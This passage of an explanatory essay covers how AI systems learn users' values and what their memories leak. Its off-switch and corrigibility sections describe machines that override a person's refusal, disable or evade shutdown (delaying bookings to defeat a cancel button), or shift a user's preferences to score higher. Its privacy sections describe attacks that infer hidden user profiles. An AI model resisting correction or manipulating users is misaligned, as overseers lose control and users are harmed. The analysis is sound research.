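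Profiles can also treat one part of someone's life as the whole person. Behavior latticing observed one participant only during her spring break, and she felt that several of its statements described only who she was that week. Another participant found that it had presented the time he spent cooking with friends as a problem for his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that he should cook less, which was a judgement the software had added.

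Models sometimes infer too much from a single remark. When one of Yun and colleagues' participants mentioned a cheap but good kebab, the AI took this as evidence that he didn't care about wealth, and gave him a 2 where he had given himself a 5. Its answers to the three questionnaire items about wealth also tended to contradict each other. Developers can detect these contradictions without asking the user anything, by checking whether the model gives similar answers to similar questions. Jokes cause related errors, as when the model in *Value Faces* took a participant's joke to his mother literally and gave him a low rating for universalism.

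A high confidence score doesn't rule out any of these mistakes. One participant told Day that she lived as if she were embarrassed to exist. The AI concluded with 95% confidence that never being shamed by anyone was very important to her, and gave her 6 out of 6. She had given herself a 3, and explained that she didn't really care what other people thought of her. The AI had quoted her correctly but confused a feeling about herself with a concern for her reputation. To catch this, the system would have had to ask her what she meant.

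## Acting before the values are fully known

Sometimes the travel assistant has to book before it has finished learning. Suppose θ could still be anywhere from 14.0° to 56.3°, and the assistant can choose a fast trip at (1, 0), a cheap trip at (0, 1) or a mixed trip at (0.7, 0.6). The fast trip is best for anyone below 26.6°, and the mixed trip from there up to 60.3°. The assistant can pick the trip that is worth most on average, pick the one that can't turn out to be a bad mistake, or leave the choice to the traveller.

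### Average worth and largest regret

A system that knows someone's values only roughly can still work out how wrong each decision might be. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) sets out the standard method, the *minimax regret* rule. The system finds the largest possible regret of each decision and takes the decision for which it is smallest. USERALIGN also uses the largest possible regret to decide when to stop asking questions. The figures for the three trips are as follows.

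| Trip | Worth at 14.0° | Worth at 56.3° | Largest regret | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.970 | 0.555 | 0.33 | 0.799 |
| Cheap | 0.243 | 0.832 | 0.73 | 0.563 |
| Mixed | 0.825 | 0.888 | 0.15 | 0.897 |

A traveller at 56.3° loses 0.33 by getting the fast trip instead of the mixed one, and a traveller at 14.0° loses 0.73 by getting the cheap trip instead of the fast one. No traveller in the range loses more than 0.15 with the mixed trip, so it is the cautious choice.

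The averages assume that all the angles in the range are equally likely, and the mixed trip has the highest average too. But a trip's average worth is the same as its worth at the average weights, so the assistant books what it would book if it were certain that θ was about 35.2°. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the general point that an agent can replace its uncertainty about rewards with the expected reward and behave no differently, as long as it can't learn any more. If the assistant always books the trip with the highest average worth, its uncertainty affects what it does only when the traveller can still tell it something.

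The two rules can disagree when some angles are much more likely than others. Suppose data from other travellers suggests a 90% chance that θ is 20° and a 10% chance that it is 50°. The fast trip is then worth 0.910 on average and the mixed trip 0.868, so averaging favours the fast trip. Minimax regret still favours the mixed trip, because a traveller at 50° would lose 0.27 by taking the fast trip, while a traveller at 20° would lose only 0.08 by taking the mixed one.

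Averaging seems right for small, frequent bookings if the probabilities come from good data, because occasional losses matter little in the long run. If the probabilities are mostly guesswork, or a mistake would be hard to undo, I expect most people would prefer a limit on the loss. Minimax regret provides one. Regan and Boutilier (2012) explain in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that no other choice can beat the minimax choice by more than the minimax choice's largest regret, whichever possible reward is the true one.

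### What one more answer changes

Suppose the assistant first asks the question that splits the range at 35.3°. If the traveller picks the cheaper option, θ is between 35.3° and 56.3°, where the mixed trip is always best. Its largest regret is therefore zero, and the assistant can book it. If the traveller picks the faster option, θ is between 14.0° and 35.3°. The fast trip's largest regret falls to 0.10 while the mixed trip's stays at 0.15, so the fast trip becomes the cautious choice.

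Another cautious rule, *maximin*, is to pick the option with the highest worst-case worth. In the lower half, a system using maximin would still book the mixed trip, because its worth never falls below 0.825, while the fast trip's falls to 0.816 at 35.3°. But these worst cases belong to two different possible travellers. Regan and Boutilier consider regret more intuitive because it compares the trips for the same possible traveller.

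Under minimax regret, adding a trip that the assistant doesn't book can, oddly, change which of the other trips it books. Suppose a fourth trip at (0.5, 1) appears while θ could be anywhere between 14.0° and 35.3°. The new trip would suit a traveller at 35.3° so well that the fast trip's largest regret rises to 0.17. The mixed trip's largest regret is still 0.15 and the new trip's is 0.24, so the assistant switches from the fast trip to the mixed one. A ticket seller who knew the rule could add trips to steer the assistant's choice.

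The assistant could also show the traveller the fast and mixed trips and let them choose, instead of asking about 35.3°. If all angles from 14.0° to 56.3° are equally likely and the traveller chooses without error, this raises the average worth of the booking from 0.897 to 0.919. An assistant that maximises average worth should therefore ask for this choice only if the burden of answering is less than about 0.02 on the same scale. A more cautious assistant, which minimises its largest regret, would ask more often, accepting a burden of up to 0.15, because the answer removes a possible loss of that size.

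An AI system may need to learn little about a person's values to choose a good plan. Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 randomly generated planning problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. Their system asked simulated users whether a particular reward was above a given number. One version always asked about the least precisely known reward. The other gave priority to rewards that mattered to the current plan or the strongest alternative. The second version found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average, while 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. The first reduced the uncertainty to 15.6%, but its regret fell more slowly.

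A larger test, on sharing computing resources between servers, had 900 rewards. The regret-based system brought its regret close to zero after 200 questions about only 12% of the rewards. A version based on maximin asked about 68% of them and made worse decisions. This is good evidence that a system can serve someone well while leaving most of their values unknown. However, the simulated users never made mistakes, and real people would find it hard to say whether an outcome is worth more than 0.6.

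### Choosing for the worst case that fits the evidence

When several reward functions fit the evidence, most reward-learning methods pick one and act as though it were true. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that nothing ensures that this choice is good, and that the methods don't estimate how much the person could lose from it.

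They separate the evidence from what a system will use it for. The rewards that fit all the evidence form the region, which they call the feasible set. The intended use has its own loss function, which gives the cost of each possible output under each possible reward. The system then chooses

robust output = the x that minimises the maximum of loss(r, x), over rewards r in the region

The *uninformativeness* of the evidence for that use is the loss that remains in the worst case. For booking one of the three trips, the loss is regret, so the robust output is the mixed trip and the uninformativeness is 0.15.

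We might instead want to estimate how much more the traveller values the fast trip than the mixed one. Across the range from 14.0° to 56.3°, this difference varies from −0.33 to 0.15. The robust estimate is the midpoint, −0.09, which could be wrong by up to 0.24. The traveller's choices are therefore a better guide to which trip to book than to how strongly the traveller feels about it.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles questions of this second type. It finds the smallest and largest differences that fit the evidence, then reports their midpoint as its estimate and half the distance between them as the largest possible error. They illustrate it with a simulated driver, Alice, who values the objects she passes on a three-lane road. Her true preference for always steering right over always steering left is 0.39. After six pieces of evidence about her tastes, it could still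 be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL estimates 0.20, with an error of at most 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary reward fitting the evidence could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

The estimate is off by only 0.19, partly by luck. The range includes zero, so the evidence doesn't establish which way Alice would rather steer. The large possible error is useful because a designer can see from it that they need to collect more evidence or settle for a weaker guarantee. The simulation is a small illustration, and the algorithm covers only some kinds of evidence and some uses. But Lazzati and Metelli prove that, under a technical condition on the region, the data and computation the algorithm needs grow at a manageable rate with the size of the problem.

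These guarantees all assume that the true reward is in the region. The traveller whose employer refunded most of the fare had a true angle of 60°, but three work trips narrowed the range to 14.0–26.6°. The fast trip is best everywhere in that range, so its largest regret is zero and a robust assistant would book it. On a private journey, that booking would give the traveller 0.37 less reward than the mixed trip.

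### Why a machine might defer

A traveller could catch such mistakes if the assistant proposed each trip and waited for approval. Researchers use *assistance games* to study whether a machine has any reason to wait. In these games, a person and a machine both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, the machine can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can approve the action or switch the machine off. Acting is worth U to the person, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The machine's reason to wait is

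gain from deferring = E[U × chance that the person approves] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over what the machine considers possible. If the person approves exactly when U is at least zero, the gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad for the person.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains this with an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Its value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with all values equally likely. If Rob books without asking, the average value is 10. If Rob defers by proposing the hotel first, Alice approves it 60% of the time, when it is worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is already 90% sure that she wants the hotel. Deferring is then worth 0.9 ×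 45 = 40.5 and booking outright is worth 40, so Rob still has a small reason to defer.

This reasoning holds only if Alice's decision carries information about what she wants. If a random event such as a lightning strike switched Rob off, Rob would learn nothing from it and would do better to prevent it. The person also has to be fairly good at judging. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The machine does better to defer when it is unsure and the person is reliable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that just five statistics determine what the machine does. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds that a machine without uncertainty will disable its off switch if the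 person is not fully rational.

Uncertainty is not enough on its own, however, because a small chance of error can outweigh a small gain. Suppose Alice's answer misleads Rob with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. In the case where Rob is 90% sure, deferring is now worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. If ε is 2%, Rob does best to book the hotel even after Alice says no, because there is still a 16% chance that she wants it. Booking gains 45 if she does and loses 5 if she doesn't.

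Rob still has no reason to avoid asking, since an agent that is free to ignore the answer can't expect to be worse off for hearing it. Neth therefore distinguishes asking from deferring. An assistant that asks "shall I book this?" may be collecting evidence or letting the traveller decide, and the traveller can't tell which until they say no.

Whether Rob ignores Alice depends on how confident Rob was beforehand. The off-switch game was meant to reduce designers' need to specify someone's values correctly, but as Neth points out, they now have to specify the machine's initial beliefs about those values correctly, which is probably just as hard. The proof also assumes that the machine maximises expected value and updates its beliefs perfectly. Some decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that do without precise probabilities, can lead a machine to turn down free information.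 Designers who choose a cautious rule such as minimax regret therefore can't assume that the machine will defer.

### When the true values are outside the model

A more serious objection is that the machine's model of the person may be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct and advises the machine. But there is a 10% chance that a programming error has flipped a sign, making the machine value the −50 outcome at 54. A machine with this error takes the risky action whatever the person says, because it values both outcomes of that action at more than 1.

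In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and the risky action is the harmful one. The person's average loss from these cases is 2.5, more than they can gain from all the other cases together. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it. The faulty machine is uncertain about the person's values, as the theory recommends, but the true values are not among the possibilities it considers, so more evidence won't lead it to them.

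Missing features can have the same effect. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that infer from a person's orders how much weight the person gives each feature, then do what seems best under those weights. With a correct model, such a robot does at least as well as one that obeys every order, and better if the person makes mistakes. But a robot whose model lacks some of the features people care about obeys less than it should.

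Suppose the traveller asks for a coastal train at (0.5, 0.4) because of the view. The mixed trip is both faster and cheaper, so no θ between 0° and 90° explains the request. An assistant that relies on its formula would treat the request as a mistake and book the mixed trip.

Milli and colleagues found that adding irrelevant features, by contrast, makes a robot more obedient, so they recommend giving it a more complex model than it seems to need. This is good for safety but bad for privacy, because an assistant with twenty features would estimate twenty things about the traveller. I think it would be better for a travel assistant to keep the small model and obey any order it can't explain.

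The Alignment Forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* accepts that wrong models are a problem for assistance games, but adds that any method can fail if designers implement it badly. That is a fair reply to a general complaint about programming errors, but it is less convincing for an off switch, because people need the switch most when something else has gone wrong.

A related problem can arise even without a programming error. Once an assistant has learned all it expects to learn, it no longer has any uncertainty that would give it a reason to defer. If it is sure that θ is 19°, it will treat a traveller's objection to an expensive trip as a mistake. That would be reasonable if θ really were 19°, but the traveller with the refund could not correct the assistant.

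Carey shows that a switch the machine has to obey works better. If the person orders the safe action and shuts the machine down when it disobeys, they get 1 when the machine works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. A travel company can provide such a switch as a cancel button that works regardless of the assistant's estimate of θ. The remaining danger is that the machine finds a way round the switch, for example by waiting to book until just before departure, when cancelling no longer brings a refund.

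Rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown doesn't solve this. In one of Carey's examples, a large reward for shutting down leads even the correctly programmed machine to switch itself off, so it never does anything useful. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three requirements for a solution: people can safely turn the machine off, the machine neither blocks nor forces the use of the switch, and it does its job well the rest of the time.

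### A driver's test for an assistant's values

A person could test an assistant before relying on it, rather than waiting for it to make mistakes. Brown and colleagues compare this to a driver's test. The test only has to show whether acting on the assistant's values would always be acceptable to the person, without revealing everything about those values.

They count an assistant as exactly aligned if every plan that is best by its own reward function is also best by the person's. The aligned reward set contains all the reward functions that meet this condition. An assistant with weights w′ is certain to be in the set if

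w′·(Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0, for every situation s, every action a that is best for the person there and every action b that is not

The formula resembles the one for the consistent reward set, but the left side must be strictly greater than zero. Suppose a traveller's true angle is 20°, so the fast trip is best. An assistant at exactly 26.6° scores the fast and mixed trips equally. Its weights are consistent with booking the fast trip, but it could also book the mixed one. The strict inequality excludes this assistant, along with one whose weights are all zero.

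The mixed trip is best for a traveller at 40°. To test an assistant completely, the examiner needs to ask only two questions, whether it would choose the mixed trip over the fast one and whether it would choose the mixed trip over the cheap one. Any assistant with θ between 26.6° and 60.3° passes. Its θ may be 20° away from the traveller's, but it will still book the same trip when choosing among these three.

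Brown and colleagues also found two-question tests for more complicated behaviour. In one small simulated world, a robot has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. A question about taking a longer path and another about entering the water are enough to check any robot that fits their assumptions. An examiner who can observe only the robot's actions cannot verify it exactly, because a robot that acts correctly once may act differently the next time.

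In a driving simulator, an algorithm learned a simulated person's values from comparisons and then wrote the test. The best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of these needed only six questions, selected from 100 comparisons that the simulated person had answered. Collecting more than 50 comparisons improved accuracy very little. In a pilot with real people's preferences, a test reached 72% accuracy. This suggests that the approach can work with people, but the result is not strong enough to justify licensing a car.

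The theory makes two large assumptions. One is that the assistant consistently acts on a reward function and answers accordingly. An assistant that had learned which answers examiners like could pass without sharing the person's values, like Kumar and Garrabrant's student who prepares with past papers. The other is that both sides describe the world with the same features. If the traveller cares about comfort but every question concerns speed and price, an assistant can pass and still book an uncomfortable seat. Brown and colleagues reply that newer methods let robots detect when their features can't explain what a person does and ask for help with the missing ones.

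A test about three trips also doesn't cover a fourth. Brown and colleagues prove that two designed environments would be enough to check an agent, to within a chosen tolerance, across infinitely many environments with the same situations and rewards. The examiner would have to know the person's reward function, be free to design the two environments, and see everything the agent would do in them. The result is interesting in theory, but a traveller couldn't meet those conditions.

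### Which version of the person counts?

An assistant that passes this year may fail next year because the traveller has changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual models to let a person's reward function change over time, partly because of what the AI does. In one example, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. It isn't clear whether the assistant should follow her earlier instruction or respect what she wants now.

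An AI that judges each moment by what the person wants at that moment can score better by changing what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 points the first time, but it also makes him enjoy them, so each one after that scores +100. Over more than two rounds, the AI gets its highest score by converting him. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have a similar objective, so they may also score better by changing their users.

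The travel assistant could have the same incentive. The best of the three trips is worth 0.89 to a traveller at 26.6°, while the fast trip is worth 1 to someone at 0°, who cares only about speed. An assistant that maximised satisfaction over many years would gain by encouraging the traveller to stop caring about money. These figures assume that the traveller's weights have the same overall length before and after the change, which bookings can't confirm. The apparent gain in happiness could therefore come partly from the scale the designers chose.

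If an AI judges everything by a person's original values, it gains nothing by changing them, but it can also trap the person in them. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI learns his values, the AI will keep showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences at the start and then encourages unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

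Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for people whose values change and find flaws in all of them. Some reward undesirable influence, and others are so cautious that the AI's best option is often to do nothing. Making an AI plan less far ahead can reduce its reasons to influence people, but sometimes gives it new ones. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whether a person's earlier or later wishes should take priority.

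For booking trips, it is probably enough for the assistant to judge each booking by what the traveller wants now, and to give the booking no credit for changes in θ. Alice's case is harder because she asked the assistant to resist her later wishes. It could ask her at the outset how long the instruction should last and what would cancel it, so that she at least makes that decision herself.

### Widening or discarding the region

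The assistant should widen its region when the evidence has become weaker but is still relevant. Suppose the traveller hasn't booked anything for a year, and the assistant adds 5° at each end to allow for gradual change. The range then runs from 9.0° to 61.3°, and the mixed trip's largest regret rises from 0.15 to 0.20. The mixed trip is still the cautious choice, so the assistant loses little by allowing for the age of its information. The 5° is a guess, but designers could replace it with an estimate of how much travellers' choices usually change in a year.

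Widening also makes sense when the traveller answers a repeated question differently. The assistant can keep the angles on both sides of that question's boundary until it asks again.

Adding degrees to the range wouldn't help with a request that no weights can explain. Milli and colleagues propose a way to notice this problem early. They prove that a robot using the weights that best explain a person's orders should obey the first order it receives, as long as some weights in its model make that order the best choice. If the robot would disobey a first order, it is probably missing a feature and should obey instead. So when the traveller asks for the coastal train, the assistant should book it without adjusting θ, which has nothing to do with the view.

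The assistant should discard a region if it is based on choices made in a different situation. Choices about refunded work trips shouldn't limit the range for private trips, so the assistant needs a separate region for each. A new baby or the loss of a job can also make old choices a poor guide, and the traveller can say so without giving the reason. If the assistant goes back to the full range from 0° to 90°, the mixed trip is still the cautious choice, though its largest regret rises to 0.40. At most two error-free answers, to "fast or mixed?" and then "mixed or cheap?", would bring the largest regret back to zero.

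## What a user model can reveal about a person

Once an assistant acts on what it has learned about someone, other people may be able to learn it too. Suppose the travel assistant has concluded that θ is 30°. Anyone who can read the traveller's messages may be able to infer private facts that the messages never mention, and anyone who gets into the assistant's memory can read what it has stored. A ticket seller who sees neither can still infer θ from the trips the assistant books.

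Closing one of these leaks leaves the others open. Deleting the messages doesn't delete the stored profile, and even a well-guarded profile still affects the bookings.

### Private facts in harmless text

A traveller who asks for a bus that arrives before the early shift at the hospital reveals little about θ but probably something about their job. Language models are good at this kind of inference. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) gave models real Reddit profiles and had them infer facts such as the writer's location, income and sex. The first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of the top three was right up to 95%. Anonymising the text first gave little protection.

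This is an early result, and newer models are probably at least as accurate, since they interpret text better and have more general knowledge. Reddit users often write at length about their own lives, though, so a few messages about trains would probably reveal less. The low cost and speed may matter more than the exact accuracy. An investigator could always piece together one person's life from their posts, but the models needed about a hundredth of the money and 1/240 of the time that people did, so a company could do it for all its customers.

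People are poor at noticing what their words reveal about them. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, surveyed 240 adults in the United States. Each participant read four short comments and rated how likely it was that a language model could infer each of eight facts about the writer, such as age, occupation or place of birth. Each comment revealed exactly one of these facts. In one, the writer said that since turning 30 they got more respect from the people they drove around, which was enough to infer that the writer was a taxi driver.

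Participants recognised the revealed fact 48% of the time, while random guessing would have given 40%. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

Someone who answered "likely" to everything would have recognised every revealed fact, so these figures don't distinguish skilled participants from suspicious ones. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated a score that gives equal weight to spotting the revealed fact and to ruling out the other seven. Participants averaged 0.58, against 0.40 for random answers. But random answers score low partly because the neutral option always counts as wrong. A participant could have scored 0.50 without reading the comments by answering "unlikely" to everything, so 0.58 is only a small improvement.

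Wang and colleagues then told participants which fact each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer that fact. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. One comment began by saying that an MBA had felt right and opened doors. One participant hid the writer's level of education by changing "MBA" to "my degree". Another deleted "career-wise" but kept "MBA", and the model could still infer the level of education. Given the same information as the participants, ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time. Rescriber, a tool that looks for personal details and replaces them, succeeded at most 24% of the time, even counting only the comments in which it found something to replace.

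Paraphrasing was the most common approach but the least effective, because it usually left the clue in place. Vaguer wording worked better. In a comment about a ghost in a Munich palace, ChatGPT removed the palace's name but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, so a model could still infer the city. A participant hid the city by calling the palace a local ghost story spot and the monarch a man.

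Wang and colleagues chose synthetic comments that each contained a clue to personal information. The survey therefore measures how often people miss such clues, but not how often their own messages contain them. Participants might also have been more careful with facts about themselves. After learning what a model could infer, 28% of them were not at all concerned about any of the four comments they read.

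### What assistants keep in memory

A language model can make these inferences from new text without retaining them, but memory features allow an assistant to keep what it learns. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, was a list of notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that ChatGPT wrote these notes during conversations and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats, and in 2026 it rebuilt ChatGPT's memory around a more capable version. This process combines information from many conversations without the user asking ChatGPT to remember it, and updates the result over time.

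In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore. ChatGPT takes into account that the user likes photographing wildlife, needs strong air conditioning to sleep and dislikes cramped seating when dining alone. These details improve the plan, but they also show how much a system can learn about a person from ordinary requests.

According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but it may leave out details. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a note that ChatGPT made from it, so a user who wants to remove a fact has to find every place it is stored. ChatGPT may also use remembered details, such as where someone lives or what they eat, to write web searches, which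 can send those details outside the conversation.

According to Anthropic's *How does Claude’s memory work?*, its assistant Claude saves memories as separate topics during a chat, either by itself or when the user asks. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reports that an August 2026 change lets users see and edit everything Claude remembers. Since then, Claude has left out sensitive subjects such as health, race, religion and politics unless the user turns them on. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* adds that memory itself is on by default for individual accounts, and that Claude doesn't store government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status at all.

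These pages describe what the companies intend. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT's older list of notes contained. Eighty regular users requested their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated it to the researchers. The donated data included 2,050 saved memories.

ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without an explicit request. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for phrases like "remember" and "note that". Their examples are all in English, and many participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed some requests. Even so, ChatGPT probably created most of the memories without being asked.

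About 28% of the memories contained personal data, such as names, and 7% contained data that European law specially protects, mostly about health. OpenAI's policy was not to save such sensitive information unless the user asked. More than half of the memories (52%) contained psychological information. Most of these recorded what the person wanted, but one described a fear of failure over big career decisions. A language model labelled the memories. It agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on the psychological categories but only 74% of the time on the legal ones, so the 28% and 7% figures are rough.

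Most of the memories were accurate. Dash and colleagues had a language model compare each one with the user's past messages. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, a request for bands like Nirvana became a note that the user likes Nirvana. The guess is reasonable, but the user might have been buying a present.

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested five assistants in June and July 2026. They invented two people, gave each about 83 personal facts, and revealed the facts in ordinary conversations without asking the assistants to remember anything. They then deleted the chats, looked at the memory that users can see, and asked the assistants about each fact. Finally, they deleted the stored memories too, waited 48 hours and asked again.

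| Assistant | Facts it kept | Facts in the memory that users can see | Direct questions that still revealed the fact after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 26.7% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 40% | 0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 0.6% |

The gap between the first two columns is a serious problem for anyone who wants to check their own profile. ChatGPT's visible memory showed users about half of what ChatGPT could recall, while Gemini and Copilot showed users none of what they could recall.

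The deletion results are harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that deletion can take time, so some of these facts may have disappeared later. Deleting Copilot's stored memories reduced its rate only from 24.8% to 23.8%, but after a different set of training conversations, the rate following deletion was 1.9%. The audit used two invented people and free accounts, so one failed deletion could explain much of the difference. It also took place before Anthropic's change in August, so it can't show how well Claude's new defaults work.

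A stored profile can also reach other people through the assistant's actions. Of the five assistants tested, only Gemini would send emails by itself. In conversations set up to provoke a leak, Gemini put the targeted fact into an email to an outside recipient in 31.9% of attempts, although the conversation hadn't mentioned that fact. Over the whole test, 71% of the facts leaked at least once, including a home address, an immigration status and details of a miscarriage. Gemini mostly protected identifiers such as ID numbers. The test shows that such leaks are possible, but not how often they happen in normal use, because it was designed to cause them.

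### What an assistant's choices give away

An assistant's actions can reveal what it remembers about a user, even if the company hides the memory completely and refuses every question about it. The assistant still has to act on what it knows, and the people it deals with can see what it does.

Suppose one person's AI assistant asks a colleague's assistant to suggest restaurants for a meeting, without mentioning food preferences, and gets only vegetarian places. The colleague may be vegetarian, or the area may have good vegetarian restaurants. If the colleague's assistant later orders vegetarian catering for an event somewhere else, the first explanation becomes much more likely, even though nobody asked about the colleague's diet and the assistant never stated it.

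*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an outsider could learn about a user from a personalized assistant's responses. Its method, UMPeek, uses only responses to ordinary requests, with no access to the user's account, records or stored profile. It accepts a claim about the user if the assistant's choices support it and none contradict it.

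The study used four existing benchmarks: PersonaMem-v2 (multiple-choice questions), PersonaLens (everyday tasks), ETAPP (the use of software tools) and LoCoMo (questions about long conversations). Combining these with three memory systems gave nearly 49,000 test cases. The recovery score is 1 if a method finds every relevant fact about the user and adds nothing false, and 0 if it finds none.

UMPeek scored 0.619, and the best of seven earlier attacks scored 0.100. UMPeek also scored highest on every combination of benchmark and memory system, with scores from 0.467 to 0.817, so the leak doesn't depend on how a system stores its profile. The sixfold difference exaggerates how much better the method is, because several of the earlier attacks try to extract stored text, which they couldn't reach in these tests. A fairer comparison is with a version of UMPeek that makes about the same number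 of requests in a fixed order, ignoring the assistant's earlier choices. On a smaller sample, that version scored 0.281 and the full method scored 0.651.

Li and colleagues also tested commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, using invented users. With at most three requests, UMPeek averaged 0.500 and the best alternative 0.180. In one case, a request for lesser-known places in Iceland produced suggestions suited to photography, which revealed the user's hobby. They tested only 20 facts per service, and the difference on Google's could be due to chance. They also first confirmed that the service had kept each fact, so the scores don't measure how much of everything a user says would leak.

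They then tried three defences. One checks whether each response is appropriate to disclose, and another checks what the recipient could do with it. The strongest compares each choice with the one the assistant would have made for a stranger, and withholds choices that reveal too much. The table shows the average recovery score (lower is better) and the assistant's task score on each benchmark (higher is better).

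| Defence | Recovery | PersonaMem-v2 | PersonaLens | ETAPP | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks whether disclosure is appropriate | 0.32 | 0.664 | 0.273 | 0.118 | 0.095 |
| Considers what the recipient could do | 0.44 | 0.682 | 0.236 | 0.390 | 0.404 |
| Compares the choice with a stranger's | 0.19 | 0.482 | 0.155 | 0.356 | 0.288 |

Without a defence, recovery in this test was about 0.49. The strongest defence cuts this by more than half, but it scores lower at the task on all four benchmarks than the defence that considers the recipient. Some loss in task performance is hard to avoid, because the choices that reveal something about the user are often the ones that make the assistant useful. But allowing more leakage doesn't always improve task performance. On ETAPP, the defence that checks each disclosure leaks more than the strongest one and does much worse at the task.

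### Why deleting the source text is not enough

Companies have good reasons to replace a user's long history with a short profile. Li and colleagues cite a study in which summarising key facts reduced the exact recovery of planted strings by 64–76% while preserving nearly all of the system's recall for personalisation. Someone who breaks into such a system finds fewer embarrassing messages. But a summary made for personalisation keeps the information that affects the assistant's decisions, and those decisions can reveal it.

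Suppose the travel assistant has deleted every message and booking and keeps only θ = 30°. A ticket seller sees it choose the express over the slow train, and then the minibus over the hire car. If the seller knows roughly how the assistant scores trips, the seller can infer from these choices that θ is between 14.0° and 56.3°, the same range the assistant inferred from the traveller's own choices. The assistant's choices may be better evidence than the traveller's, because it applies its formula consistently, while a person sometimes picks the trip they like less.

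Knowing θ more precisely is worth money to the seller, who can use it to find out which traveller will pay more. For a traveller at 30°, the original train is worth 0.79 and the night bus 0.57. If the seller raises the train fare until its cheapness score falls from 0.2 to 0, the train is still worth 0.69, so the assistant still books it. For a traveller at 40°, the same increase would make the bus the better choice. At the old fare, the assistant would have booked the train for both travellers, so the extra precision didn't improve the booking.

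A small profile limits what an assistant can reveal. If the assistant acts only on θ, a seller can learn only θ and whatever they guess from it, such as the traveller's budget, however long they watch. An assistant that uses scores on ten of Schwartz's values to recommend news, charities and holidays could reveal a little more of the profile with each kind of task. But an outsider may learn more about the person from those ten scores than from a pile of old messages, because the messages have already been interpreted to produce the scores.

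### How often these leaks do harm

For any of this to hurt a user, someone else has to want the information, have the necessary access, succeed in getting it and then use it against the user. These studies mostly measure the chance of getting the information. Wang et al., Jarin et al. and Li et al. used invented people. Staab et al. and Dash et al. used real people's data, but they examined what a model could infer or what a company had stored, and did not trace whether anybody misused it. None of the figures therefore measures the share of users who come to harm.

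The success rates may also differ outside the tests. Jarin and colleagues had their invented people reveal facts from every category, from medical history to finances, which many users wouldn't do. But real users may chat with an assistant for years rather than for a few dozen conversations, and a determined attacker could use stronger methods than the researchers did.

Wrong inferences can do harm as well, and a high accuracy rate doesn't make them rare. Suppose 1% of an assistant's users have a certain illness, and a model correctly classifies 90% of the people who have it and 90% of those who don't. Among 1,000 users, it would identify 9 of the 10 who are ill and wrongly label 99 of the 990 who aren't. More than nine in ten of the people it labelled as ill would be healthy, and an insurer that trusted the labels could treat all 99 of them unfairly.

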